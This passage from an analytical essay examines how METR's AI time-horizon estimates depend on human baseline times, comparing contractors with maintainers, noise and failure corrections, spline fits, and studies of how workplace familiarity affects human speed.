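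People probably use file names to decide which files to open, whereas a model can read every file in seconds. If so, the extra 29 minutes reflected a difficulty specific to people. This example shows that a newcomer's time can more than double without the task becoming harder for AI, though one task and one model are too little evidence to tell how common this is.

### Instructions and forgotten basics

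On short tasks, contractors often spend 25% to 75% of their total time on the instructions. Kwa and colleagues regard this time as a fixed overhead, unrelated to how hard the task itself is. It makes up almost none of the time for a long task, so contractor times overstate the difficulty of short tasks relative to long ones.

Suppose the overhead is always four minutes. A task recorded at 8 minutes then contains 4 minutes of work, and a task recorded at 4 hours contains 3 hours 56 minutes. The recorded times differ by a factor of 30, but the amounts of work differ by a factor of 59. If an old model's horizon was 8 minutes and a new one's is 4 hours, the horizon has doubled 4.9 times in recorded time and 5.9 times in work. Overhead therefore inflates weak models' horizons by a larger proportion than strong models', which makes progress look slower than it was.

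METR avoided the problem for its shortest tasks, the SWAA suite, by building a separate web app to time them. Its usual setup adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is more than the whole length of a two-second task. The timing method therefore changes at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. Success rates also jump at that point, perhaps partly because of this change.

Contractors spent over a quarter of their time looking up forgotten facts. If that share is similar for short and long tasks, the lookups lengthen all task times by about the same proportion, which raises every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time.

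### Leaving out the failures

METR counts only successful attempts, which shortens the recorded times. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 3 and 5 hours, and the others give up after 6 hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. If the other two would each have needed at least 6 hours to finish, the mean for all four is at least 4.8 hours, about a quarter longer.

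Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because of the cost of collecting more attempts, and partly because many failures seemed uninformative about how difficult a task is for a model. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted.

The payment scheme could reward people for abandoning a task, so more of them quit early. People who would have finished slowly were presumably the most likely to quit, so the average leaves out their long times. The bias is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues expect that their ratings for these tasks may be too low, in which case the ratings would understate what AI systems can do and perhaps also how fast they are improving.

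ErnestScribbler estimated in November 2026 that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours. Whether METR should make that correction depends on why people failed. A contractor's failure is evidence of a hard task if they worked all day and got the wrong answer, but not if they left after 20 minutes for better-paid work.

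### The contractors' own horizon

METR can also apply its method to people by fitting the same curve to the contractors' successes and failures. This gives the contractors a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although one would expect about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, the result means that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals whose times define the scale.

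Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low because of the contractors' incentives. A contractor who realises that a task will take all day may be better off dropping it, and METR then records a failure whether or not that person could have finished. Contractors have more reason to quit longer tasks, so the success rate falls to 50% at a shorter task length than it otherwise would.

The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway. METR requires the same 50% success rate from an AI system at every task length, although people become less reliable as tasks get longer. The post instead compares AI systems with the contractors' actual reliability, and estimates that AI systems would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

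The post is right that a fixed 50% success rate can be a stricter standard than people meet. On a task where only 40% of contractors succeed, a model that succeeds half the time outperforms them. But the contractors were free to quit a task, which an employee with a deadline usually isn't, so their 1.5 hours is best read as a minimum for what such people can do.

### How far off a recorded time can be

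Even without a consistent bias, individual times are noisy. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry looked at tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, for which Barry used the geometric mean of the successful times. Barry also checked the researchers' estimates for tasks that METR later timed, and about 80% were within a factor of four.

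Averaging several attempts reduces the error. Barry modelled the logarithm of a single time as having a standard deviation of 0.78, which shrinks with the square root of the number of successful attempts. For an estimate the standard deviation is 1.05. Those values imply the following:

| Basis of the task's length | Factor within which 80% of values fall |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
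| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 |
| A researcher's estimate | 3.8 |

The figure for estimates may make them look more accurate than they are. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, but METR uses them mostly for tasks that nobody has completed, which may be harder to judge.

The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so random errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose ten tasks each really need eight hours. With errors of the size Barry found, about two of them would receive estimates of 20 hours or more. A model that can do eight-hour work would solve those two and get credit for 20-hour work, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Noise lowers 80% horizons, because long tasks with short recorded times produce failures at lengths where the model should be reliable.

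Nobody can remove the noise from the data directly, so Barry used a technique called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate):

1. Add further random errors to the task times and recalculate the horizon, repeating this 200 times for each amount of added noise.
2. Fit a curve, horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(bλ), where λ is the amount of added noise and λ = 1 means as much again as the data already contain.
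3. Set λ to −1, which stands for taking the existing noise away. The corrected horizon is the published one multiplied by e^(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry warned against putting much weight on that number. When the added noise was about as large as the existing noise, the simulated horizons increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%. For frontier models generally, Barry's best guess was a reduction of about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% was possible. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise had little effect on 50% horizons.

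The corrections for noise and for failures move the estimate in opposite directions. Barry's adjustments for Opus 4.6 mostly lowered it by 25% to 40%. Combining them with ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47% gives 9 to 13 hours, close to the published 12. This is only a rough check, because the two analyses weren't designed to be combined, but it gives no reason to think the published figure is far off in either direction. Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any part of the analysis, and one that could often change the estimate by a factor of two either way.

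### Errors that all the times share

An error that affects every task the same way matters more than one that varies randomly between tasks. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly offset each other. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would arise if METR happened to recruit people who are consistently fast or slow.

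Even that factor is smaller than the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If a gap that large held across the whole collection, the choice of baseline would change horizons more than any measurement error that METR or its critics have quantified.

ErnestScribbler's variations hardly changed the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If those people work twice as fast as METR's ordinary contractors, a task they finish in 4 hours would take an ordinary contractor 8. The easy tasks would keep their ratings, so the scale would leave out one doubling between easy and hard tasks, and AI progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

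### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, an assumption that could distort the horizons even if the human times were perfect. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This made the record strictly better, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to slope more gently to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

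Kwa had written in January 2026, in a note for METR, that some kind of spline would be better. A spline is a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces. METR hadn't used one partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand. Barry then tried fitting a separate spline to each model, without improving on the simpler curves. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline to all the models together, and this worked better. Their fuller version has two parts:

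θ = f(log t) + u + e

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

- θ is the task's difficulty for AI.
- f converts human time into difficulty. It can bend, but it can't fall as t rises.
- u is a difference shared by a family of similar tasks, such as crosswords of several sizes, and e is a difference peculiar to one task.
- α is the AI system's ability.
- β is the steepness, which is the same for every system.

Importantly, the model no longer equates difficulty with the logarithm of human time. It estimates difficulty partly from which AI systems succeed at a task, so the data can show how well human time predicts difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the model on task families they had held back, it predicted success better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures.

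The spline's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes matters most for models whose horizons are in that range. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from the old, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

Instruction overhead may help explain the flat stretch, because it varies between tasks. If instructions take up 75% of a 12-minute task and 25% of a 5-minute one, the 12-minute task contains 3 minutes of work and the 5-minute task nearly 4. A constant overhead would make the line steeper in that stretch, because small differences in recorded time would correspond to large proportional differences in work. Ordinary noise is a weaker explanation, since the times for long tasks are at least as noisy and the line still rises steeply for them.

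Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability score α, which has no unit of time. After they rescaled it to minutes, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be better measures of general ability on its tasks than of duration. That supports using newcomers' times as a yardstick, but it gives an employer less reason to take "12 hours" literally.

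Nguyen and Fithian's analysis takes the human times as given, so it can't show whether those times are right. The link between time and difficulty may also be weak outside software. They note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success when it tried its method on video understanding.

### Durations for the longest tasks

As METR adds longer tasks, it depends more on estimates. The share of tasks that rely on them rose from about 12% in the first version of the collection to 29% in the later version, which Fithian and Nguyen analysed.

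The tasks that METR added in November 2026 are longer still. Kinniment and colleagues cover "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining" in an appendix to their update. Newsroom America reports that people had completed the tasks in the suite, but it also refers to estimated lengths, which suggests that some of the new durations were estimated rather than timed. Neither description establishes how many tasks METR timed or who estimated the rest.

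At METR's earlier pay rates, four full attempts at one 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000, and perhaps only two would succeed. An estimate costs far less but is much less certain. If estimates for week-long tasks are as noisy as the ones Barry checked, 80% of tasks estimated at 40 hours would take between 10 and 154 hours. These errors partly average out across many tasks, unless the same few people make most of the estimates and tend to err in the same direction.

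Longer tasks also may not be harder for AI in the same proportion as before. The spline could flatten again or steepen beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that checks on a straight-line model would not detect either change.

Cotra suggests that it might flatten because very long tasks are often bundles of shorter ones. An elementary school math test with a hundred 30-second questions takes 50 minutes, but a model that answers 99.9% of such questions correctly has a 90% chance of a perfect score, even if it fails at most other 50-minute tasks. Software projects are harder to divide. Cotra guesses that splitting a six-month project into parts that people could complete without knowing the whole might take two months.

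One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. The math test would count as a 30-second task, because a hundred people could answer one question each. For a software project, the team's time would still depend on how well its members knew the code.

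## Maintainers, contractors and AI agents on the same software issues

In 2025 METR gave the same software issues to maintainers, contractors and AI agents. This is still the most direct comparison of the two human baselines, and it is the source of the slowdown factor of 5 to 18. However, it has times from both maintainers and contractors for only four issues.

### How METR ran the comparison

An issue is a bug report or a request for a change in a software project. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository of code for analysing AI evaluations. They split one in two because it described two unrelated pieces of work, which made six. METR's staff needed the changes for their own work, and the models had not seen the issues or their solutions in training. Unlike the HCAST tasks, the issues were not designed to need little context or to suit an automatic grader.

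One issue was mostly an error message from a chart-drawing step that had failed because it couldn't save an image to the expected place. Another had a short title about reweighting and a one-sentence description: the existing bootstrap did not reweight runs. An outsider would have to work out which weights this meant and where the code was, which someone who worked on that analysis would already know.

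METR recorded how long maintainers took and asked outside contractors to attempt the issues. It also ran three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1, between 5 and 12 times on each issue. Maintainers graded the results by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's proposed change before merging it into the shared code:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incorrect, and needs a fundamental rewrite |
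| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before anyone can merge it |
| 0.75 | Has small flaws, but a maintainer could merge it |
| 1 | A maintainer could merge it as it is |

METR also tried using contractors as graders, but they agreed with one another much less than maintainers did. The correlation between graders was 50% to 60% for contractors and 88% to 91% for maintainers.

### The two sets of times

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Slowdown factor | Contractor's score |
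|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chart-drawing step fails | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8: bootstrap does not reweight runs | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9-2: half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The maintainers needed 35 minutes in total for the four issues, and the contractors needed nearly six hours. The geometric mean of the four slowdown factors is about 12.

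Two of the contractors' times are not quite comparable with the maintainers'. On issue 9-2, the contractor worked on a slight variant of the issue. On issue 8, the contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that scored only 0.25 and that a maintainer would not merge. This is the only issue a contractor didn't finish, and it sets the lower end of METR's range. On the three issues where contractors produced a mergeable solution, they took 14 to 19 times as long as the maintainers.

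Those three issues each took maintainers about five minutes. METR has no contractor times for the other two, which took maintainers 20 and 235 minutes. The experiment therefore can't show how much longer a contractor would take on an issue that takes a maintainer half a day.

### Contractors and models had different problems

Unfamiliar tools such as DVC slowed the contractors, while the models struggled with the surrounding code. The clearest example is issue 11, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files and took very little programming skill. A maintainer finished in under five minutes, presumably because they already knew what each file was for. A contractor took about an hour and a half, and the result was good enough to merge despite small flaws. The models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 attempts, which is what one score of 0.25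 and eleven zeros would produce, and the other two models scored zero on every attempt.

On issue 9-2, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all five attempts, although the contractor needed 69 minutes. So the models did not simply perform like contractors. If contractors are slow because of unfamiliar tools and models fail because of unfamiliar code, another project that uses only common tools but has tangled code might take contractors less time without being any easier for the models.

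People who know the code may be able to supply some of what the agents lack. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports on developers who worked on software issues with an AI agent. They resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent expert knowledge, and 2 of the 7 where they didn't. With so few issues, the difference could be due to chance, and developers may have had more to offer on issues they already understood well.

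### Whose times predict the models' results?

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but that their results were "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times. METR's curve makes it possible to put numbers on this claim. With o1's 39-minute horizon and the same steepness as before (β = 0.86), the predicted chances of success on issue 1 are:

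Maintainer's time: σ(0.86 × (ln 39 − ln 5)) = 0.85

Contractor's time: σ(0.86 × (ln 39 − ln 81)) = 0.35

The same calculation for all four issues gives:

| Issue | Prediction from maintainer's time | Prediction from contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

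On average, the contractors' times come much closer. The other two models give the same result, assuming that their curves are as steep as o1's:

| Model | Horizon | Mean prediction, maintainers' times | Mean prediction, contractors' times | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 min | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

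The maintainers' times would have to be about 8 times as long to match the scores of o1 and Claude, and about 20 times as long to match GPT-4o's. The contractors took 12 times as long as the maintainers on average, which is between these two figures.

The scores include partial credit, so they are not strictly success rates, but this makes little difference for o1. If every attempt received one of the four possible scores, o1's averages imply that maintainers could have merged five or six of its six solutions to issue 1, and four or five of its five solutions to issue 9-2. Its success rate averaged over the four issues would then be 41% to 50%, still closer to the contractors' 33% than to the maintainers' 80%.

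The contractors' times are much less impressive issue by issue. They are all fairly similar, so they imply that o1 had roughly a one-in-three chance of success on every issue, but o1 nearly always succeeded on two issues and never on the other two. The average squared error is 0.17 for predictions from the contractors' times and 0.28 for those from the maintainers' times. Predicting 50% for every issue would have given an error of 0.19, almost as good as the contractors' times and better than the maintainers'.

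Four issues are also too few to establish whose times better predict o1's results. If o1 either can or can't solve a given issue, so that repeated attempts add no information, the probability that it solves exactly two of the four is 30% based on the contractors' times and 15% based on the maintainers'. That favours the contractors' times by only two to one. The two issues without contractor times add some evidence against the maintainers' times, because all three models scored zero on both. Based on the maintainers' times, o1 would have only about a 6% chance of solving two or fewer of the six issues.

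### Predicting success and deciding whether to use AI

tuesdaybornwhale, who wants people with full context to set the times, thinks METR should have concluded from this experiment that its main research measures the wrong thing. But the experiment tested which times predict an agent's success, and the maintainers' did worse. Their times matter for a separate decision, whether using the agent saves any work.

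In METR's data, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to check each solution, and contractors took 8. Contractors took a little over twice as long as maintainers to check a fix, but many times as long to write one.

Suppose o1 makes one attempt at each of the four issues, solving issues 1 and 9-2 and failing the others. A person checks every attempt and then does the failed issues from scratch:

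| Who checks and repairs | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 35 min | 14 min checking + 25 min on failed issues = 39 min |
| Contractors | 356 min | 32 min checking + 206 min on failed issues = 238 min |

Using the agent cuts the contractors' time by a third but adds four minutes to the maintainers' time. That increase is small enough that faster checking could reverse it, and METR found that easy issues were generally much quicker to grade than average. The contractors' saving is less certain than it looks, because they graded inconsistently and might merge a bad fix.

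### Hand grading may explain part of the result

o1's 39-minute horizon comes from tasks that a program graded, but maintainers graded the internal issues by hand. Hand grading is usually stricter, and a stricter grader lowers an agent's scores in the same way that a harder task would. The maintainers' times may therefore have predicted too much success partly because the grading changed.

A later METR experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes. The model's horizon was about one hour, so a rough prediction from the maintainers' average is:

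σ(0.86 × (ln 60 − ln 78)) = 0.44

When METR graded the solutions with tests that the maintainers had written, 38% passed (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). The maintainers' times fit this result well. No contractors attempted the issues, but if they had taken five times as long as the maintainers, the predicted pass rate would have been 17%, just below the interval. Maintainers' times may therefore be a better predictor than contractors' times when grading is automatic, the opposite of what METR found on its own code.

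METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. At a 44% success rate, six or seven would have been ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own. Three of the four also had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring each of the four up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took.

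Differences in context may explain part of the contrast between the two experiments. METR judged that the 18 issues needed no private knowledge, because the projects were well documented and their developers discussed everything in public. It also gave the agent a working development environment. Under those conditions, contractors might have taken less than five times as long as maintainers, which would have made the two sets of times harder to tell apart.

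Newer agents show a similar gap between automatic and human grading. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. METR cautions that these horizons are less stable than its usual ones because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but it considers the large gap its most robust finding about them.

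Changing the grader can therefore shift a horizon by about as much as changing the human baseline. Both changed at once in the internal experiment, because METR compared horizons based on contractors' times and automatic grading with results on maintainers' issues, as graded by maintainers. To separate the two effects, METR would have needed tests for the internal issues as well as human grades.

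The maintainers' decisions were also noisy. METR measured this by having them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without telling them so, and they accepted only 68%. If METR's own maintainers had been equally strict in the internal experiment, even a perfect fix would have passed only 68% of the time. The predictions for o1 would then fall to 0.54 using the maintainers' times and 0.23 using the contractors', and the observed 0.43 would be closer to the maintainers' prediction. METR's maintainers show little sign of having been so strict. Among the fixes for which METR published scores, they gave full marks to both of the maintainers' own and to two of the contractors' four. Still, a change in grading could easily reverse the result.

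### How far the slowdown factor generalises

A slowdown factor of 12 could be well off even for METR's own repository, though not by nearly enough to eliminate the gap between contractors and maintainers. Each contractor's time appears to come from one attempt. If these times vary as much as Barry found in METR's other timings, that variation alone gives a plausible range of roughly 8 to 20. Maintainers' times add more uncertainty, since an error of two minutes matters a lot on a five-minute job. If issue 1 took a maintainer three minutes, its slowdown factor would be 27; if it took seven, the factor would be 12.

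The maintainers may also have had a head start beyond their familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues don't identify who wrote the issues, but in a small internal project, the maintainers who fixed them quite possibly wrote them too. Someone who reports a bug has often investigated it already. If a maintainer had spent 15 minutes finding the cause of issue 1 before the timing began, the full job would have taken 20 minutes, and the slowdown factor would fall from 16 to 4.

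The results may also depend on the choice of repository. METR's code had few users and relied on tools that some professional programmers had never encountered, which probably made it unusually hard for outsiders. A large public project with good documentation might be easier for them, or harder because of its size.

Agents' results seem to depend on the repository even more than people's do. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared how long proposed changes took to be resolved in 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' changes as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Resolution time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure difficulty directly, but the finding is still a reason to expect that a comparison of AI and human performance would give different results in other repositories.

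The slowdown factor is also a poor guide to METR's main collection of tasks, which need much less context than the internal issues, so dividing every published horizon by 12 would overcorrect. Kwa and colleagues also note a bias in the other direction, because METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer and so finish sooner. An ordinary new hire might have taken even longer than the contractors on the internal issues.

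### No later study has timed both groups

No later published study appears to have timed maintainers and contractors on the same issues. METR's main research list includes none, and neither does *Notes*, its collection of shorter studies, which runs to November 2026. The two later experiments on maintainers' issues tested newer agents but timed no contractors. In the 2026 study, METR asked the maintainers how long they would need to write each fix themselves, which gives an estimate of only the maintainer baseline.

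Repeating the experiment with the same four issues would no longer reveal much. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the maintainers' times predict an average success rate of 98% and the contractors' times 86%, and four issues are too few to distinguish between those rates.

The two predictions would differ again on longer issues. Based on the maintainer's time, the same model has a predicted 72% chance of success on an issue that takes a maintainer four hours. If a contractor needed 12 times as long, or 48 hours, the prediction based on the contractor's time would be 23%. But each contractor attempt would cost $2,400 to $4,800 at METR's earlier hourly rates, and METR would need several attempts at each of many issues, preferably from more than one repository.

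## How familiarity with a job changes speed

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, but on only four small issues in one repository. Most studies of people working without AI found much smaller gaps, usually less than a factor of two, but they mostly measured a month's output or a patient's outcome rather than how long someone took on one unfamiliar task.

### How much skill alone can explain

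METR's contractors might have been slower partly because they were weaker programmers. Skill could account for the whole gap, judging by a famous figure from a 1966 experiment with 12 professional programmers. Grant and Sackman reported that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program.

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) explains that the 28:1 figure is wrong because it pools people who worked at a terminal with people who submitted programs in batches and waited two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the programmers also wrote in assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language, and two of them were the slowest of all. Without these three, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

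Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is misleading because the ratio grows as more people take part. Prechelt instead split each group into a slower and a faster half and compared their median times. In data covering 61 tasks and 614 people, the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Most participants were computer science students, and some saved time by handing in poorer work. But a 1984 field study of 166 professional developers found nearly the same ratio between halves, 1.9. Barry's estimate of the spread in METR's contractors' times implies a somewhat higher ratio of about 2.9.

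People in such experiments usually start with the same information, so the differences come mainly from skill, effort and chance. If METR's maintainers were all as fast as Prechelt's fastest quarter and its contractors all as slow as the slowest quarter, that would explain a factor of about 3. METR's average slowdown was a factor of 12, which leaves about 4 for context and any head start the maintainers had. The real difference in skill was probably smaller, since METR recruited its contractors for their ability.

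### How long new developers take to catch up

If newcomers mainly lacked general skill, experienced recruits should catch up with their colleagues sooner than graduates do. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues) tested this in eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers. It measured how long new hires took to match the median existing employee in the number of changes submitted to the shared code, lines changed and files changed.

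Experienced recruits took longer to catch up than entry-level hires. Developers with more than three years' experience took about 6% longer to reach the median for lines changed, 22% longer for files changed, and about 20% longer to submit their first change. Managers may have given them harder work, so the result doesn't show that experience is useless, but it suggests that much of what new hires lacked was specific to Microsoft. In a survey of recent recruits, 267 of 405 said that poor documentation delayed their first change, and many also blamed the wait for access permissions.

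Microsoft kept the actual durations confidential, so the study gives no slowdown factor. In a follow-up paper, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) say only that new hires often take several weeks to become as productive as existing employees.

Other kinds of familiarity take longer to develop. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Wan, 2023) followed more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022 and found that their networks of working contacts still lagged well behind those of established staff after six months. Earlier work by Zhou and Mockus, cited in their *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (2014), found that developers took three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. The same paper cites a finding that tasks took almost three times as long when the people involved worked at different sites. Outside contractors may be similarly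 slowed if they can't easily reach the people who know the code.

The time someone needs to catch up doesn't measure how much slower they were at first. A developer could be 10% slower than colleagues for three years, or ten times slower for a week.

### What repetition does

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) used monthly records from Safelite, an American windshield replacement company, to follow 1,225 installers from their first month. After a year, an installer fitted 53% more windshields per day than at the start, so a new installer took about 1.5 times as long for each one. The gain was 62% for installers paid by the hour and 37% for those whose pay depended on the number they fitted. Some of the gain may reflect greater effort, particularly among those paid by the hour.

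These figures compare each installer with their own earlier record. Comparing newcomers with established workers would have exaggerated the effect of learning, because weaker installers tended to leave. Among hourly-paid staff, those who left within six months had fitted 37% fewer windshields in their first month than those who stayed. The same bias could affect a comparison of contractors with maintainers, since maintainers have stayed with a project.

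Shaw and Lazear couldn't separate context from skill. They had no data on the installers' previous experience, and windshield-fitting skills carry over from one employer to another. Some recruits were probably learning the trade itself, so context alone would account for less than the factor of 1.5.

Industrial engineers often describe the gains from repetition with a learning curve:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

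- T(n) is the time a worker needs to do the task for the nth time.
- T(1) is the time they need the first time.
- b determines how quickly the time falls.

Take an accountant who spends 10 hours on a monthly report the first time, and suppose that each doubling of the number of reports cuts the time by 20%. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32, and the later times are:

T(2) = 10 × 2^(−0.32) = 8 hours

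T(4) = 10 × 4^(−0.32) = 6.4 hours

T(12) = 10 × 12^(−0.32) = 4.5 hours

After a year, the accountant needs less than half the original time. On the same curve, matching METR's factor of 12 would take about 2,250 reports, or nearly 190 years. The curve also never levels off, whereas real workers stop improving. Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found large gains in the first few months but no noticeable improvement after six months. At Safelite, output peaked in the second year and then declined.

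The learning curve describes the effect of practice but leaves out the effect of context. A new bug is a first attempt (n = 1) for both the maintainer and the contractor, but the maintainer is faster because context has already reduced their T(1), the time a first attempt takes. A worker can also gain context all at once, as when a colleague mentions which file to look in. A worker who changes employer keeps the benefit of past repetitions but loses much of the context.

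### The same surgeon at different hospitals

Surgeons who operate at several hospitals provide the best evidence on context, because they take their skill and practice with them while the nurses, equipment and routines change. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) analysed more than 38,000 heart bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

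Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital from the patient's condition, the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital, and the number of operations the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere.

- About 18 more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) went with a fall in the predicted death rate from 1.8% to 1.5%.
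- Ten more operations elsewhere (also one standard deviation) changed it by about 0.01 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If surgeons gained only general skill from operating, each operation they did elsewhere should have helped about as much. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two effects only about 3% of the time.

The comparison doesn't fully control for skill. Most of the surgeons worked at one hospital, so the estimates also depend on differences between surgeons, which the recent death rates capture only roughly. Busy surgeons might also get a hospital's best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for this by including each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, the benefit of operating at the same hospital remained, but the difference between the two effects became less certain (p = 0.13).

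The benefit was also modest. Huckman and Pisano calculated that if a typical surgeon who split their operations 60/40 between two hospitals moved them all to the main one, their patients' death rate would fall from 3.0% to about 2.7%. They framed the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), as a study of freelancers, which makes it relevant to METR's contractors. But a death rate can't be converted into a slowdown factor, and these surgeons already knew both hospitals, so someone entirely new to a hospital might do worse.

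*Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,374 operations at an American academic hospital, each timed from when the patient entered the operating room to when they left. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity between the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who assists within the sterile area, saved 1.9 to 3.7 minutes, or about 2% to 3% of a two-hour operation. This estimate is causal only if the paper's assumptions about what else affects both staffing and duration are correct.

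Tuzcuoglu and colleagues excluded pairs who had worked together fewer than five times, which left out the people most like a contractor on the first day. An earlier study, cited in *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, included strangers and found a much larger effect. Operations were 40 minutes shorter when the surgeon had performed at least 40 operations with the same team members than when they had never worked together. The surgeons with familiar teams may also have had more practice, so familiarity might not explain the whole difference.

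### Temporary and permanent nurses

Contract nurses resemble METR's contractors even more closely. An agency sends them to cover for absent staff, often at very short notice and with little or no introduction to the unit. *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2014) compared contract nurses with permanent nurses in 151 units at 76 hospitals of the US Veterans Administration. It used records of 907,993 patients to compare how long each patient stayed with the stay predicted from their diagnosis and other characteristics.

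An extra hour of care per patient per day from permanent registered nurses shortened stays by 3.4%, while an extra hour from contract nurses had no detectable effect. Even at the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the contract nurses' effect was less than a quarter as large. Overtime by permanent nurses helped at least as much as their regular hours, so the difference wasn't simply due to hospitals filling gaps in the schedule.

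Skill is also an unlikely explanation, because earlier research had found no significant differences in education or experience between contract and permanent nurses. But contract nurses tend to arrive when a team is already missing someone, and that disruption may explain some of their apparent ineffectiveness.

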